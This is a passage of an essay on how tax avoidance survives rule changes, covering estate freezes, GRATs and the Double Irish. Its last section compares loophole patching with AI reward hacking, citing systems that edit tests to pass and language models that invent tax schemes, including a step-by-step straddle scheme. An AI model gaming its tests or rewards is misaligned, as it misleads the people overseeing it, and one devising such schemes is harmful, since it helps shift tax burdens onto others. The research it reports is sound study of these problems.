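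European lawmakers are debating whether groups covered by the global minimum tax should still have to report cross-border tax arrangements. The lawmaker leading the committee discussions opposed an exemption in November 2026, according to *EU Tax Reporting Break Would Send 'Worst Signal,' Panel Told* (Pinner, 2026). An exemption would hide some avoidance that the minimum tax was never meant to stop. A group that uses a scheme to cut its effective rate in one country from 25 to 15 percent owes no top-up tax, and without a report the authorities may not learn of the scheme.

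## Can a broad rule last? Estate freezes from 1987 to annuity trusts

Minimum taxes have survived with exceptions, but Congress has also repealed a broad rule against avoidance. In December 1987 it enacted section 2036(c) of the tax code to stop estate freezes, a way of avoiding estate tax. Less than three years later it replaced the section with a new set of rules, and wealthy families soon used one of them to avoid the same tax.

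### How an estate freeze works

The United States taxes large fortunes when their owners die. It also taxes large gifts, so that people can't avoid the estate tax by giving everything away first. In 1990 the rates ranged from 18 to 55 percent. In an estate freeze, an owner fixes the value of what she will leave and passes the later growth to her heirs.

Suppose a widow owns a company worth $10 million. She exchanges her shares for preferred shares, which pay a set dividend and have a fixed value of $9 million, and common shares, which are worth the remaining $1 million. She keeps the preferred shares, gives the common shares to her son, and reports a gift of $1 million. When she dies, the company is worth $25 million. Her estate includes $9 million of preferred shares, and her son already owns the other $16 million. The $15 million of growth escapes estate tax, which saves the family $8.25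 million at a 55 percent rate.

The Treasury Department accepted this result if the owner valued her gift honestly. Michael Graetz, a Treasury official, told senators in June 1990 that owners often did not, according to the hearing record, the Senate Finance Committee's *Estate Freezes* (1991). The preferred shares usually carried "noncumulative" dividends, which the company never had to make up if it skipped them. A mother who controls the company has little reason to collect such dividends, because money left in the company makes her son's shares more valuable. Appraisers still assumed she would collect them.

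If the widow's preferred shares were really worth only $5 million, she gave her son $5 million but paid gift tax on only $1 million. If her estate later valued the preferred shares at their true worth, the missing $4 million would escape both gift and estate tax.

### The broad rule and its opponents

If an owner gave away a disproportionately large share of a business's potential growth but kept an interest in its income or other rights in the business, section 2036(c) counted the whole business as part of her estate. The widow's estate would have included all $25 million. Replacing the preferred shares with a partnership interest would not have helped her, since the section covered any interest of this kind.

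The 1987 law also covered people who had not undervalued anything. Suppose a shopkeeper retired, gave the common shares to the daughter who would run the shop, and kept preferred shares to live on. Even if he valued the gift correctly and paid the tax on it, his estate would owe tax on growth that his daughter's work produced. Senator William Roth complained that the law had made it easier to pass property to a stranger than to a child.

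*Estate Planning in the Nineties* (Begleiter, 1997) cites an article that called the section "the monster that ate estate planning". The article's title also listed instalment sales, options, employment contracts and leases among the things eaten. Congress substantially amended the section in 1988, and the IRS issued guidance on its interpretation of the section. Senators Tom Daschle and David Boren still introduced a bill to repeal it. Boren said the section was complex, broad and vague, and threatened family firms in small towns.

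The opponents had little data. Boren asked how many freezes had taken place before the law, and Graetz said nobody could know, because many owners had claimed they made no taxable gift and so had nothing to report. The Treasury estimated that repeal without a replacement would cost $1.02 billion from 1991 to 1995. The annual cost would rise from $3 million to $470 million over those years, because the government would lose the tax only as owners died.

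### A list of what is allowed

By 1990 even the Treasury agreed that the section was too broad, because it taxed growth when the abuse was in how gifts were valued. The Treasury supported repeal only with a replacement. The American Bar Association, other professional groups, and the tax lawyers of the New York State Bar Association also wanted a replacement.

They disagreed about how to write it. Daschle suggested treating every arrangement as legal except the bad ones, which the law would name. A task force of lawyers had similarly proposed listing particular rights that appraisers should ignore. Graetz answered that estate planners were "a remarkably creative lot" who would describe ways around such a list at their first conference after it became law. He preferred a draft that gave no value to most rights an owner kept and counted only fixed payments the owner would actually receive.

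Congress largely followed this approach. On 5 November 1990 it repealed section 2036(c) retroactively, according to FindLaw's *New Chapter 14 Rules Affect Buy-Sell Agreements*, and added a new chapter of valuation rules to the tax code. The replacement was still a broad rule, but it had a safe harbour, a form of arrangement guaranteed to satisfy the law.

One of the new rules, section 2702, was aimed mainly at the grantor retained income trust, which the New York lawyer Richard Covey had publicised in 1984. In Begleiter's example, someone puts $1 million into a trust for ten years, keeps the income, and leaves the rest to her heirs. At an official interest rate of 10 percent, ten years of income counted as $614,457, so she reported a gift of only $385,543. But she could fill the trust with shares that paid almost no dividends. She would then receive little income, and her heirs would get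 the full $1 million plus its growth.

Under section 2702 the income she keeps is valued at zero, so she has made a gift of $1 million. The section makes an exception if the trust pays her a fixed amount, or a fixed percentage of its assets, at least once a year. Congress chose these forms of payment because they are easy to value.

### The grantor retained annuity trust

Planners built a new trust around the exception for fixed payments. In a grantor retained annuity trust, or GRAT, the owner (the "grantor") puts in assets and receives a fixed annuity for a few years. Anything left at the end goes to her heirs. Her taxable gift is the value of the assets minus the annuity's value, which is calculated with an official interest rate.

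Suppose she puts in $10 million of shares for two years and the official rate is 5 percent. To make the gift almost zero, she sets the yearly payment A so that

A ÷ 1.05 + A ÷ 1.05² = $10 million

which gives about $5.38 million. On paper she has kept everything. The result depends on how fast the shares really grow.

| $ million | Shares grow 15% a year | Shares do not grow |
|---|---|---|
| Put into the trust | 10.00 | 10.00 |
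| Value after one year | 11.50 | 10.00 |
| Left after the first payment | 6.12 | 4.62 |
| Value after two years | 7.04 | 4.62 |
| Second payment | 5.38 | 4.62 (0.76 short) |
| Left for the heirs | 1.66 | 0 |

If the shares grow 15 percent a year, the heirs receive $1.66 million free of gift and estate tax. At a 40 percent rate, that saves the family about $665,000. If the shares do not grow, the trust runs out of money and she gets all of them back. She has lost only the fees, and she can put the same shares into a new trust the next day.

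The trust can therefore save tax even if the shares do no better than the official rate on average. If they are equally likely to gain 15 percent a year or to lose 5 percent a year for the two years, the heirs get either $1.66 million or nothing, which averages $830,000. Someone who sets up five trusts in a row over ten years has a 97 percent chance that at least one will work, if each has an even chance of success independent of the others. The main risk is that the owner dies during the term, which makes the assets taxable again, so a short term suits an older owner.

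Congress had seen part of this problem. In explaining section 2702, the Senate warned that official tables tend to undervalue gifts because taxpayers choose which property to give and when. But the section kept the tables for valuing annuities, so an owner can still choose to give shares when she expects them to grow faster than the official rate.

The 1990 draft also contained a rule that might have stopped the GRAT. When an owner gave away the common shares of a business, the draft valued them at no less than 20 percent of the business's equity, because a right to future growth is worth something even if its present value looks small. If a similar minimum had applied to the $10 million trust, the grantor would have made a taxable gift of $2 million and owed $800,000 in tax, more than the trust was likely to save.

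### The *Walton* case

The IRS tried to make GRATs more costly by regulation. It counted only the annuity payments due during the owner's life as something she had kept, because she might die before the trust made all its payments. As *Coming To A Wal-Mart Near You* explains, this method always left some taxable gift, even if the annuity was expected to use up the whole trust.

Audrey Walton, a member of the family that founded Walmart, challenged the regulation, with Covey as one of her lawyers. In April 1993 she had set up two GRATs, one for each daughter, and put $100 million of Walmart shares into each for two years. The share price then fell from $27.69 to $26.19. Both trusts ran out of shares, each about $14.5 million short of what it owed her, and the daughters received nothing.

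The IRS still wanted $4.5 million of gift tax. It valued each gift at $3.8 million on the day Walton created the trust, while she valued it at $6,195. The United States Tax Court ruled for her without dissent in *Walton v. Commissioner* (2000). It reasoned that nobody can make a gift to her own estate, so an annuity that continues to pay the estate is a single annuity for a fixed term. The court struck down the regulatory example on which the IRS relied. The IRS accepted the result in 2003, according to Riker Danzig's *IRS Accepts “Zero Value” Gift To GRAT* (2016).

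Under the regulation, an owner would have owed gift tax each time she set up a trust. If the IRS's percentage in Walton's case applied to a $10 million trust, she would report a gift of about $382,000 and owe about $153,000 at a 40 percent rate, whether or not her shares went up. She could still gain from a trust that she expected to do well. After *Walton*, by contrast, she could try repeatedly and pay almost nothing except fees.

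### How much the trusts cost, and attempts to limit them

In 2013 Covey estimated that GRATs might have cost the government about $100 billion over the previous 13 years. This is a practitioner's rough guess. It is hard to check because, as Equitable Growth's *How to bypass U.S. estate taxes* points out, the very rich do not have to report how much each trust passes on.

The best evidence on who uses GRATs comes from confidential tax records obtained by ProPublica. *More than half of America's 100 richest people exploit special trusts* (2021) found signs of GRATs or similar trusts in the records of over half of the 100 richest Americans. The true number is probably higher, since people can give their trusts any name. Laurene Powell Jobs, the widow of Apple's founder, passed on about $500 million through a series of GRATs and avoided at least $200 million of tax. Her lawyer said that her children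 would need the cash to pay estate tax on property, art and a yacht, and that most of her fortune would go to charity. Herb Simon, who built a chain of shopping malls, has set up dozens of GRATs since 2000.

The Obama administration proposed a minimum term of ten years. A term that long would have exposed the owner to a much greater risk of dying during it, and losses in bad years would have reduced the gains from good ones. In 2021 Richard Neal, the chairman of the House tax committee, proposed to make GRATs and some other trusts much less useful, and Senator Bernie Sanders proposed to go further. None of these plans became law.

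Neal's version would have exempted existing trusts, so some law firms urged clients to create trusts before it could pass. It also would not have covered the charitable lead annuity trust, which passes growth to heirs as a GRAT does but makes its payments to charity. So even a successful reform might have moved some avoidance into another kind of trust.

### Why did the broad rule fail?

Bad drafting explains much of the 1990 repeal. Even the Treasury, which had good reason to defend section 2036(c), said that it taxed the wrong thing. But opponents of the section were still dissatisfied after Congress amended it and the IRS issued guidance. Bad drafting also can't explain why GRATs have survived for so long, because a rule requiring a minimum term would be easy to write.

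The section may instead have burdened too many people. Graetz doubted this, saying that about 1 percent of people who died owed estate tax and that small businesses made up only 10 or 15 percent of the property it covered. Those figures understate the burden, since a family whose business might grow large enough to be taxed also had to pay for advice. But the number of people burdened doesn't alone decide whether a rule lasts, since Congress kept section 469 even though it restricted millions of investors. Who bears the burden may matter more. Opponents of section 2036(c) could talk about farms and village shops, while the investors hurt by section 469 had bought tax shelters.

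The remaining explanation is political influence. Grocers, car dealers, building contractors and the Chamber of Commerce all opposed the section or asked for a milder one. They did not get everything they wanted, because Congress replaced the section and the Treasury expected the 1990 draft to preserve about 95 percent of the revenue.

Influence is a better explanation for the survival of GRATs. In 2021 estate tax applied only to fortunes above $11.7 million, so a limit on these trusts would have affected few ordinary businesses. Some users have also held high office, including, according to the research group ITEP, Senator Rick Scott, Jim Justice, who was then governor of West Virginia, and the former education secretary Betsy DeVos. But not all users defend the system. Michael Bloomberg used GRATs heavily and still promised to shut down estate tax avoidance schemes when he ran for president,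 though his plan did not mention GRATs. The 2021 proposal was also part of a huge spending bill that Democrats were struggling to pass, so its failure is weak evidence about GRATs in particular.

The pattern of support for the repeal in Congress could help separate these explanations. If the burden on family firms drove the repeal, its strongest supporters should have come from states with many such firms. If influence mattered more, support should have followed donations and lobbying by people who stood to save the most tax. A future bill that limited only GRATs above, say, $50 million would provide another test. Small firms would have no reason to object to such a clear limit, so if Congress still rejected it, neither their burden nor vague drafting would convincingly explain why.

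## Does closing a structure reduce avoidance or move it? The Double Irish

For most of the shelters that governments have closed, nobody knows how much of the avoidance moved elsewhere. The evidence is better for the Double Irish, a structure that American technology and drug companies used to keep their foreign profits almost untaxed. Ireland announced in 2014 that it would end the structure. Its main users were so large that their later moves show up in tax returns, trade figures and the size of the Irish economy.

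### How the structure worked

The Double Irish is named after two companies registered in Ireland. One sold the group's products to customers in Europe and the Middle East. The other held the rights to use the group's software or patents outside the United States. The directors of this second company managed it from a place with no corporate income tax, such as Bermuda. Irish law let a company managed from abroad count as non-resident, so Ireland did not tax its profits.

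The group first had to move the rights out of the United States. If the American parent had transferred them outright, it would have owed US tax on part of what they later earned. Instead, the parent and the holding company agreed to share the cost of developing the technology, and the holding company paid for the right to exploit it abroad. Samarakoon (2023) explains in *The Effect of the Closure of the Double Irish Arrangement* that tax authorities find it hard to check the price of such a deal because new technology has no obvious market value.

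In an invented example, customers in France and Germany pay €100 for software.

1. The sales company receives the €100 and spends €29 on staff and advertising.
2. It pays €70 in royalties to a Dutch company in the same group. That leaves a profit of €1, on which it owes 12.5 cents at the Irish rate of 12.5 percent.
3. The Dutch company keeps 10 cents as a fee and pays the other €69.90 to the holding company.
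4. The holding company owes no tax in Ireland or Bermuda.

The group has made a profit of €71, before its share of research costs, and has paid about 13 cents of tax. It would have owed €8.88 if Ireland had taxed the whole profit, and €24.85 if the United States had taxed it at its 35 percent rate.

The structure included a Dutch company because Ireland charged a withholding tax on royalties sent directly to Bermuda but not on royalties sent to another EU country, as The Irish Times' *Netherlands is the meat in Google's Irish tax sandwich* explains. Some groups could probably skip this step because, according to the tax lawyer Heather Self, the Irish authorities did not charge the tax if they accepted that the royalties came from outside Ireland.

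Google's 2008 figures look much like the example. Its sales company paid $5.4 billion in royalties and reported pretax income of less than 1 percent of sales, according to The Irish Times' *How Google dines on 'Double Irish' or 'Dutch Sandwich'*. The Dutch company in the middle had no employees.

The United States generally taxed a foreign subsidiary's profit only when the group brought it home. It taxed some payments between related foreign companies immediately, but the check-the-box regulations let groups avoid this. A group could choose to treat the sales company as part of the holding company, so the United States disregarded the royalties between them for tax purposes. In 1997, when the regulations took effect, the number of Irish companies that groups treated this way rose more than tenfold, to 1,991.

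Samarakoon estimates that 134 likely users put $1.2 trillion to $1.4 trillion of profit through the structure between 1998 and 2018. Their holding companies paid 2 to 5 percent in tax in the later years.

### The closure and the Single Malt

On 14 October 2014 the Irish finance minister, Michael Noonan, announced that every company registered in Ireland would also be resident there for tax. He told the Irish parliament that the rule would apply to new companies from 1 January 2015 and to existing ones after 2020 (Oireachtas, 2014). The Irish Times' *Abolition of ‘double Irish’ in Budget follows intense pressure on Ireland* reports that the European Commission had threatened a formal inquiry.

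Ireland had lost little of its own revenue through the Double Irish, since most of the profit came from technology developed in America and sales made elsewhere in Europe. But it stood to lose jobs and investment if the users left. The plan that ended the structure therefore also promised better tax treatment for intellectual property, according to another answer in Oireachtas (2014). Self predicted at the time that American multinationals would continue tax planning after the closure, but might move to less aggressive structures and pay at least some tax.

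The new residence rule had an exception. Mondaq's *Irish Budget Statement Key Points for Multinational Companies* predicted that it would spare companies treated as resident in another country under a tax treaty. Ireland had such a treaty with Malta but not with Bermuda. A group could register a holding company in Ireland and manage it from Malta, which taxed such a company's foreign income only if the money entered Malta. Advisers called this the Single Malt. In 2018 the two countries agreed to stop it.

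The Single Malt changed little except the country from which the directors ran the company, so it was a very close substitute. It is unclear how many groups used it. Gidron, Wier and Zucman, in *Global profit shifting, 1975–2023*, estimate that multinationals shifted only $2 billion to $4 billion a year into Malta from 2016 to 2022, compared with more than $110 billion a year into Ireland. But statisticians might have counted a company registered in Ireland and managed from Malta under either country.

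### Moving the patents to Ireland

Other groups moved the rights themselves to Irish companies that paid tax in Ireland. They used capital allowances, which let a company deduct the price of intellectual property from the income that property earns.

Suppose an Irish subsidiary buys patents from a sister company in Bermuda for €10 billion. The patents earn €1 billion a year, and the subsidiary deducts €1 billion of the price each year for ten years, so it has no taxable profit from them. The seller owes no tax in Bermuda, and the group as a whole has spent nothing. A higher price means larger deductions, as with the overpriced teakettle, although tax rules require related companies to charge each other a market price.

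Before 2015, these deductions could cover at most 80 percent of each year's income from the intellectual property. Ireland removed the cap in 2015 and restored it in October 2017 for later purchases. With the cap, the subsidiary would have €200 million of taxable profit and owe €25 million, or 2.5 percent of its income, and it could carry the unused deductions forward. Christian Aid's *Impossible Structures* (2023) objects that the change did not affect the hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of intellectual property companies moved to Ireland between 2015 and 2017.

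Ireland's gross domestic product grew by about 26 percent in 2015, according to the first official estimate, though its factories and offices had not expanded by that much. If a group moves the rights to a product to Ireland, the profit on worldwide sales can count as Irish output even if a contractor makes the product in Asia and ships it to America. Boller, Luo and Sun (2024), in *The End of the Double Irish*, found a sign of this in the trade figures. From 2015, exports in Ireland's balance of payments, which records dealings between residents and foreigners, rose far above the exports that passed through customs.

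Research led by Aidan Regan at University College Dublin put the intangible assets held in Ireland at $386 billion in 2014 and almost $1 trillion in 2021. Eighty subsidiaries held 90 percent of them, and American multinationals owned nearly all of those subsidiaries.

Other companies that had used the Double Irish moved their intellectual property back to the United States. Google said at the end of 2019 that it had moved all of its intellectual property back, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Google to end use of ‘double Irish’* (2020).

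### Separating the causes

Google said its move reflected changes in Irish and American law and was in line with the OECD's efforts against avoidance. All three changed between 2014 and 2020, so a simple comparison of the two years can't isolate the effect of closing the Double Irish.

Samarakoon tried to do so with confidential American tax returns. Each of the 134 likely users had an Irish company that belonged to another Irish company and that the group ignored for US tax purposes. Samarakoon matched each user to two multinationals that lacked this structure but had similar revenue, tangible assets and foreign profit and operated in a similar number of low-tax countries. The 2017 US tax act applied to both groups, so it should not by itself have made them diverge.

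Royalties paid to the American parents did not change significantly in either group from 2015 to 2019. In 2020 they rose by about $650 million for the average user and $10 million for the average comparison company. The users' total rose by $59 billion, which suggests that only about 90 users were still in the data. A few companies account for most of the increase. When Samarakoon used logarithms, which reduce the influence of the largest companies, the effect was no longer statistically significant.

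The $59 billion equals 31 to 38 percent of the profit in the structure in 2018. Samarakoon concludes that the other 62 to 69 percent stayed abroad, but some of it may have been taxable in Ireland by then and so not continued avoidance. The study also treats 2020 as the first year of full closure, although existing companies could use the structure until the end of that year. Its data end in 2020, so any company that moved its profit to the United States in 2021 would appear to have kept it abroad. According to Boller and colleagues, royalties from Ireland to the United States passed €114 billion in 2024, so more companies probably moved their profit after 2020.

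The American tax act helps explain why so much of the money went to the United States. It cut the ordinary corporate rate from 35 to 21 percent and stopped groups from postponing US tax on foreign profits. It also set a minimum US tax of 10.5 percent on much of their foreign income, with a credit for 80 percent of the foreign tax they had paid. Some export income from intellectual property held in the United States got a rate of 13.125 percent. The table shows the approximate tax on $100 of profit from foreign sales, leaving out Irish capital allowances.

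| Where the group held the rights | Before 2018 | 2018–2019 | 2021–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irish company managed from Bermuda | $2, until the group brought the profit home | $10.50 | Not available |
| Irish company taxed in Ireland | $12.50, until the group brought the profit home | $13.00 | $13.00 |
| American parent | $35.00 | $13.13 | $13.13 |

The Double Irish still had a small advantage in 2018 and 2019, and leaving it early would have cost money. Once it closed, Ireland and the United States offered almost the same rate. The closure forced companies to move, and the American act made the United States a reasonable destination. Samarakoon's comparison measures the effect of a closure under the new American law. If the United States had still charged 35 percent in 2020, more of the rights would probably have gone to Ireland.

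The OECD project made a shell company in Bermuda harder to defend. Under its 2017 guidelines, a company should not receive the income from an intangible asset merely because it owns the asset. Irish subsidiaries with engineers and factories could more easily justify receiving that income. In *More Revenue and More Concentration*, a paper for Ireland's fiscal watchdog, Cronin (2025) counts the OECD reforms among the causes of the country's rising tax revenue.

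The European Commission's case against Apple concerned rulings that Ireland had given that one company, and it eventually forced Ireland to collect back taxes. Those payments added almost €11 billion to Irish receipts in 2024 and €1.8 billion in 2025, so they have to be subtracted before anyone uses the receipts to judge the effect of closing the Double Irish.

### Where the profits are now

Economists estimate profit shifting by comparing the profit a country's foreign-owned companies report with what they would report if they made as much profit per dollar of wages as local companies. In Ireland in 2015, foreign companies reported about $8 of profit for every $1 of wages, while local companies reported about 50 cents. If foreign companies paid $10 billion in wages and reported $80 billion of profit, economists using this method would count $5 billion as normal and $75 billion as shifted.

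In *The Missing Profits of Nations*, Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman (2022) estimated that multinationals shifted 36 percent of their foreign profits to tax havens in 2015. They based the estimate on the gap in profits relative to wages between foreign-owned and local firms in the havens, and found that differences in industry, machinery and research spending did not explain it. Gidron and colleagues extended the estimates to 2023.

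| Profits shifted, $ billion | 2015 | 2019 | 2020 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Into Ireland | 106 | 143 | 140 | 184 |
| Into Bermuda | 24 | 74 | 37 | 34 |
| Into the Netherlands | 57 | 169 | 111 | 164 |
| Into all havens | 616 | 890 | 717 | 1,038 |
| Share of foreign profits | 36% | 36% | 36% | 34% |

From 2019 to 2023, Bermuda lost $40 billion of shifted profit and Ireland gained the same amount. The combined total for Ireland, Bermuda and the Netherlands hardly changed. One would expect this if companies had moved their rights from Bermuda to Ireland, but the figures don't track individual companies, and many users of the Double Irish moved theirs to the United States instead.

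The method also counts a dollar of profit as shifted whether the haven taxes it at zero or at 12.5 percent. A company that moves its profit from Bermuda to Ireland pays more tax, yet the estimate of profit shifting stays the same.

Globally, the share of foreign profits in havens grew by 0.7 percentage points a year from 1982 to 2015, then fell by 0.3 points a year. American companies account for the whole decline since 2018. The share of their foreign profits in havens fell from 51 to 41 percent between 2018 and 2023, while that of other multinationals rose from 27 to 31 percent. This suggests that the American act, the end of the Double Irish or both mattered more than the OECD's rules, which applied more widely. Gidron and colleagues warn that the trends don't prove what caused the change. According to UNU-WIDER, a United Nations research institute, Wier and Zucman concluded in 2022 that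 the reforms had not curbed profit shifting at all. A few more years of data may therefore change the conclusion again.

### Who collects the tax

Ireland has gained. It collected €10 billion of corporation tax in November 2025 alone, more than in a whole year a decade earlier (The Irish Times, *Government collects record €10bn in corporation tax in November*, 2025). Receipts for the full year were €32.9 billion, excluding the Apple money (The Irish Times, *Ireland’s tax take hit record €106bn in 2025*, 2026). They rose again in the first 11 months of 2026, by €5.3 billion. A partner at Deloitte attributed about €2 billion of the 2026 receipts to the new global minimum tax (The Irish Times, *Corporate tax surges to €10.8bn as new top-up rate feeds through*, 2026).

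Apple, Microsoft and Eli Lilly paid 46 percent of Ireland's corporation tax in 2025, according to The Irish Times' *Record €85bn tax take as Government spending continues to climb* (2026). Eli Lilly, a drug company, paid Ireland $6.6 billion that year, largely on profits from American sales, and twice what it paid the US federal government. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Luck of the Irish* adds that early payments inflated the figure. Ireland's tax receipts also grew because these companies became more profitable, so the increase does not measure how much avoidance ended.

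The American Treasury's gain is less certain. Boller and colleagues found that multinationals with Irish subsidiaries now report a larger share of their income at home but pay a smaller share of their tax there. One reason is the low rate on export income, which explains 31 percent of the gap between the ordinary US rate and the rate 30 large companies linked to Ireland paid from 2021 to 2023.

The response also differed between industries. Many technology companies brought rights home, although Apple and Microsoft seem to have kept much of theirs abroad. Drug companies still report around 90 percent of their earnings outside the United States.

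Gidron and colleagues estimate that profit shifting cost the United States 14 percent of its corporate tax revenue in 2015 and 7 percent in 2023. But the profit shifted out of the country rose from $143 billion to $176 billion. At each year's ordinary corporate tax rate, the tax lost on that profit fell from about $50 billion to $37 billion, largely because Congress had cut the rate.

European countries where the customers live don't appear to have gained. By the same estimates, Germany's loss grew from 28 to 34 percent of its corporate tax revenue and France's from 21 to 25 percent. The Irish economist Seamus Coffey disputes the idea behind such figures. In evidence to the European Parliament, he argued that Irish subsidiaries have to pay for technology developed elsewhere, and that large royalties don't necessarily indicate aggressive tax planning. In his view, the Double Irish mainly avoided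 American tax, so Germany had little to recover when the structure was closed.

### How much avoidance moved

The tax rates give a rough idea of displacement. Suppose a company would ordinarily owe $21 in tax on $100 of profit, at the current US rate of 21%. Under the Double Irish in 2019, it paid $10.50 and avoided the other $10.50. The next table shows how much it could still avoid after the closure.

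| Where the profit went | Tax paid | Tax avoided | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland, with no capital allowances | $13.00 | $8.00 | 76% |
| Ireland, with allowances against 80% of the income | $11.00 | $10.00 | 95% |
| The United States | $13.13 | $7.87 | 75% |

On these assumptions, the closure ended at most a quarter of the remaining avoidance. The American act had already reduced avoidance by more, because it raised the tax on the same $100 from about $2 to $10.50 and cut the ordinary tax from $35 to $21.

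Displacement could be much lower for some companies. A group that paid high taxes in Germany could use its spare credits to cancel the American minimum tax on its Bermuda profits, so it might have paid almost nothing on them in 2019. If it then paid the full 12.5 percent in Ireland, the tax it avoided would fall from $21 to $8.50, and displacement would be about 40 percent. If Congress intended the low US rate on export income as a benefit, a company that brought its rights home is no longer avoiding tax on that income.

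The evidence therefore suggests that avoidance fell somewhat, but that much of it continued while Ireland, and to a lesser extent the United States, collected tax that Bermuda had not charged. The closure achieved something, because the near-zero rates of the old structure have become harder to reach, but it did not return the profits to the countries where the customers are.

The largest uncertainty is how much Irish tax the former users pay after capital allowances. Researchers could settle it by linking the profits, royalties, allowances and tax on each company's Irish and American returns from 2014 onwards. Tax authorities hold these returns but keep them confidential.

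A further test will come when companies have used up the allowances on the rights they bought between 2015 and 2017. If they stay in Ireland and pay the full rate, the allowances will have mostly postponed the tax. They could instead sell the rights to another subsidiary and start deducting the price again, much as owners of buildings did before 1986.

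## Does the tax history carry over to AI systems?

Developers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning. The system attempts a task, a program or another AI model scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The score is a proxy, much like taxable income. A system learning to write code may be scored on whether its code passes a set of tests, and sometimes it can pass by editing the tests. Researchers call this reward hacking.

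*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems, including several in which a system satisfied the letter of a task but not its purpose. Designers who find such a loophole usually close it. Like a tax authority, they must then ask whether the system will do the task as intended or find another loophole.

### The argument and two replies

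The argument that patches will fail comes from the Arbital article on the nearest unblocked strategy, in which an imaginary AI gets around each ban with a close variant of its last plan. If the argument is right, the success of patches on a weak system is poor evidence that they will work on a stronger one, because the stronger one can think of more variants.

An early example is Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that designed fleets for a naval wargame. The rules required each player to hold some ships back as fuel tenders. Eurisko used warships for this and swapped them with damaged ships at the front. The organisers slowed down such swaps from 1982, but Lenat wrote that the new rules created more loopholes than they removed. One new trick was to sink one's own damaged ships so that they would not slow the fleet.

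The article recommends listing what a system may do instead of what it may not. But such a list could also be exploited, as when tax planners built the grantor retained annuity trust (GRAT) out of a form of payment that Congress had expressly allowed.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, agreed with much of the argument but doubted that it described systems anyone would build. In a comment on the article, he wrote that a design that maximizes a goal and rules out bad solutions with ad hoc penalties "looks totally doomed". He expected reasonable developers to look for a design that does not maximize an explicit goal. The reply was that advanced systems would probably still search a wide range of options for the best one, even if their designers had meant them only to seek human approval.

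Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, suggested that a system might learn the general aim behind a set of patches. Suppose a cleaning robot breaks a white vase, and its designers forbid it to break white vases. It then breaks a blue one, and they forbid that too. After a few such rules, the robot could infer that it should not break any vase. Judges do something similar when they compare a new tax scheme with those that earlier courts rejected. But a set of examples fits more than one lesson, and the robot might learn only to avoid damage its designers will notice.

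### Can a language model design a tax scheme?

The argument assumes that a machine can find substitutes. Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, tested this on tax law. They built a dataset called Shelter Check from 36 American schemes, 29 of them from the IRS's list of abusive transactions. For each scheme, they wrote up the relevant law, the client's situation and goals, the steps, and a legal analysis. Each write-up took at least nine hours of expert work, in a field where many lawyers charge more than $1,000 an hour.

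Of the 36 schemes, ten rely on deferral and five on moving income between taxpayers. The other 21 did not fit any of Stiglitz's three methods, so the researchers added a fourth, "legal cleverness", for schemes that use the wording of the law to avoid a tax entirely. The liquidating REIT seems to be one of these. The researchers left out schemes that depend on doubtful valuations, such as syndicated conservation easements.

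In the hardest test, two language models received only the law, the facts and the goals, and had to invent a scheme. A tax expert graded each answer from 0 to 3. An answer earned a 3 if it would work legally, met the goals and made commercial sense, even if it differed from the known scheme. OpenAI's o1-preview earned a 3 on 11 of 36 attempts, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 on seven.

One of o1-preview's schemes appears to be new. It is a variation on the straddle, in which an investor holds two positions that cancel each other out. Suppose a taxpayer owns 90 percent of a common trust fund, and the fund holds a straddle with a $100,000 loss on one side and a $100,000 gain on the other.

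1. The fund closes the losing position, and the taxpayer reports $90,000 of the loss.
2. Other investors put money into the fund, which reduces her share to 10 percent.
3. Later in the same tax year the fund closes the winning position, and she reports $10,000 of the gain.

She has a net loss of $80,000 to deduct, although the straddle as a whole made nothing. Because the fund closes both positions in one tax year, the scheme avoids Congress's section 1092 restrictions on straddles. The other investors report an extra $80,000 of income, so the group saves tax only if they pay lower rates than she does. The researchers searched for an earlier description of the scheme and found none, though they could not rule out that the model had seen a private planning document.

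The models were worse at rejecting bad schemes. The researchers changed one step in each of the 36 schemes so that it could no longer work, then asked whether the result was at least "viable", meaning that a taxpayer who disclosed it might avoid penalties. The right answer was always no, but OpenAI's o3 approved 12, Google's Gemini 2.5 approved 14, and Claude 4 approved 20. When these models graded the invented schemes, their grades agreed only loosely with the expert's. A tax authority that used them to search for loopholes would still need experts to check the results. Errors might matter less to a promoter who is paid before a court reviews the scheme.

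The prompts also made the task easier than real tax planning, since they supplied the relevant passages from a body of law that runs to hundreds of thousands of pages. On the other hand, the two models that invented schemes date from 2024 and the ones that judged the schemes date from 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of what the models of late 2026 can do.

### Searching a model of the tax system

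A program can also search for schemes without a language model, if someone first translates the law into code. Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles (2025), in *Can AI Expose Tax Loopholes?*, did this for a small set of American, Irish, Dutch, Bermudian and EU rules. Their program starts with an American company that owns a patent. It can create subsidiaries and license or transfer the patent to them, and it looks for arrangements that leave the most profit after tax and set-up costs. The program examined up to about 50,000 arrangements.

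Every complete arrangement earned the same revenue in the same four countries, so differences in after-tax profit came mostly from how the law treated each one. The profits fell into distinct steps, each of which suggested a different tax structure. A second program then looked for a rule to identify the unusually profitable arrangements. The rule it learned describes the Double Irish with its Dutch intermediary, in which an Irish company managed from Bermuda licenses its rights to a Dutch company, which licenses them to others.

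Of the arrangements the rule flagged, 83 percent belonged to the profitable group. The paper reports that the rule caught 99.4 percent of that group, but its combined accuracy score (F1) of 0.743 implies about 67 percent, so two labels have probably been swapped. A more important limit is that the researchers chose the laws with this structure in mind, so their program rediscovered a scheme within a small set of possibilities that already included it.

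In *Detecting tax evasion*, Hemberg, Rosen and colleagues (2016) simulated tax schemes that evolve to escape audits while audit policies evolve to catch them. When they tried the simulation on a partnership scheme called iBOB, the contest oscillated, as the numbers of competing species can in nature. However, they assumed from the start that each scheme the authorities eliminate is replaced by another, potentially more profitable one. The simulation illustrates how this could happen but is not independent evidence that it does.

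### Patching the rules while a model trains

The closest test of the argument is *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026). Liu, Mou and colleagues built 72 simulated rule systems covering subjects such as finance, health care and immigration. For 32 of these, they took real regulations and removed amendments that had later closed loopholes. Training then repeats four steps.

1. A language model reads the rules, the scoring system and any patches so far, and writes a plan. Nobody tells it to look for loopholes.
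2. A second model works out what the plan would achieve and gives it a score.
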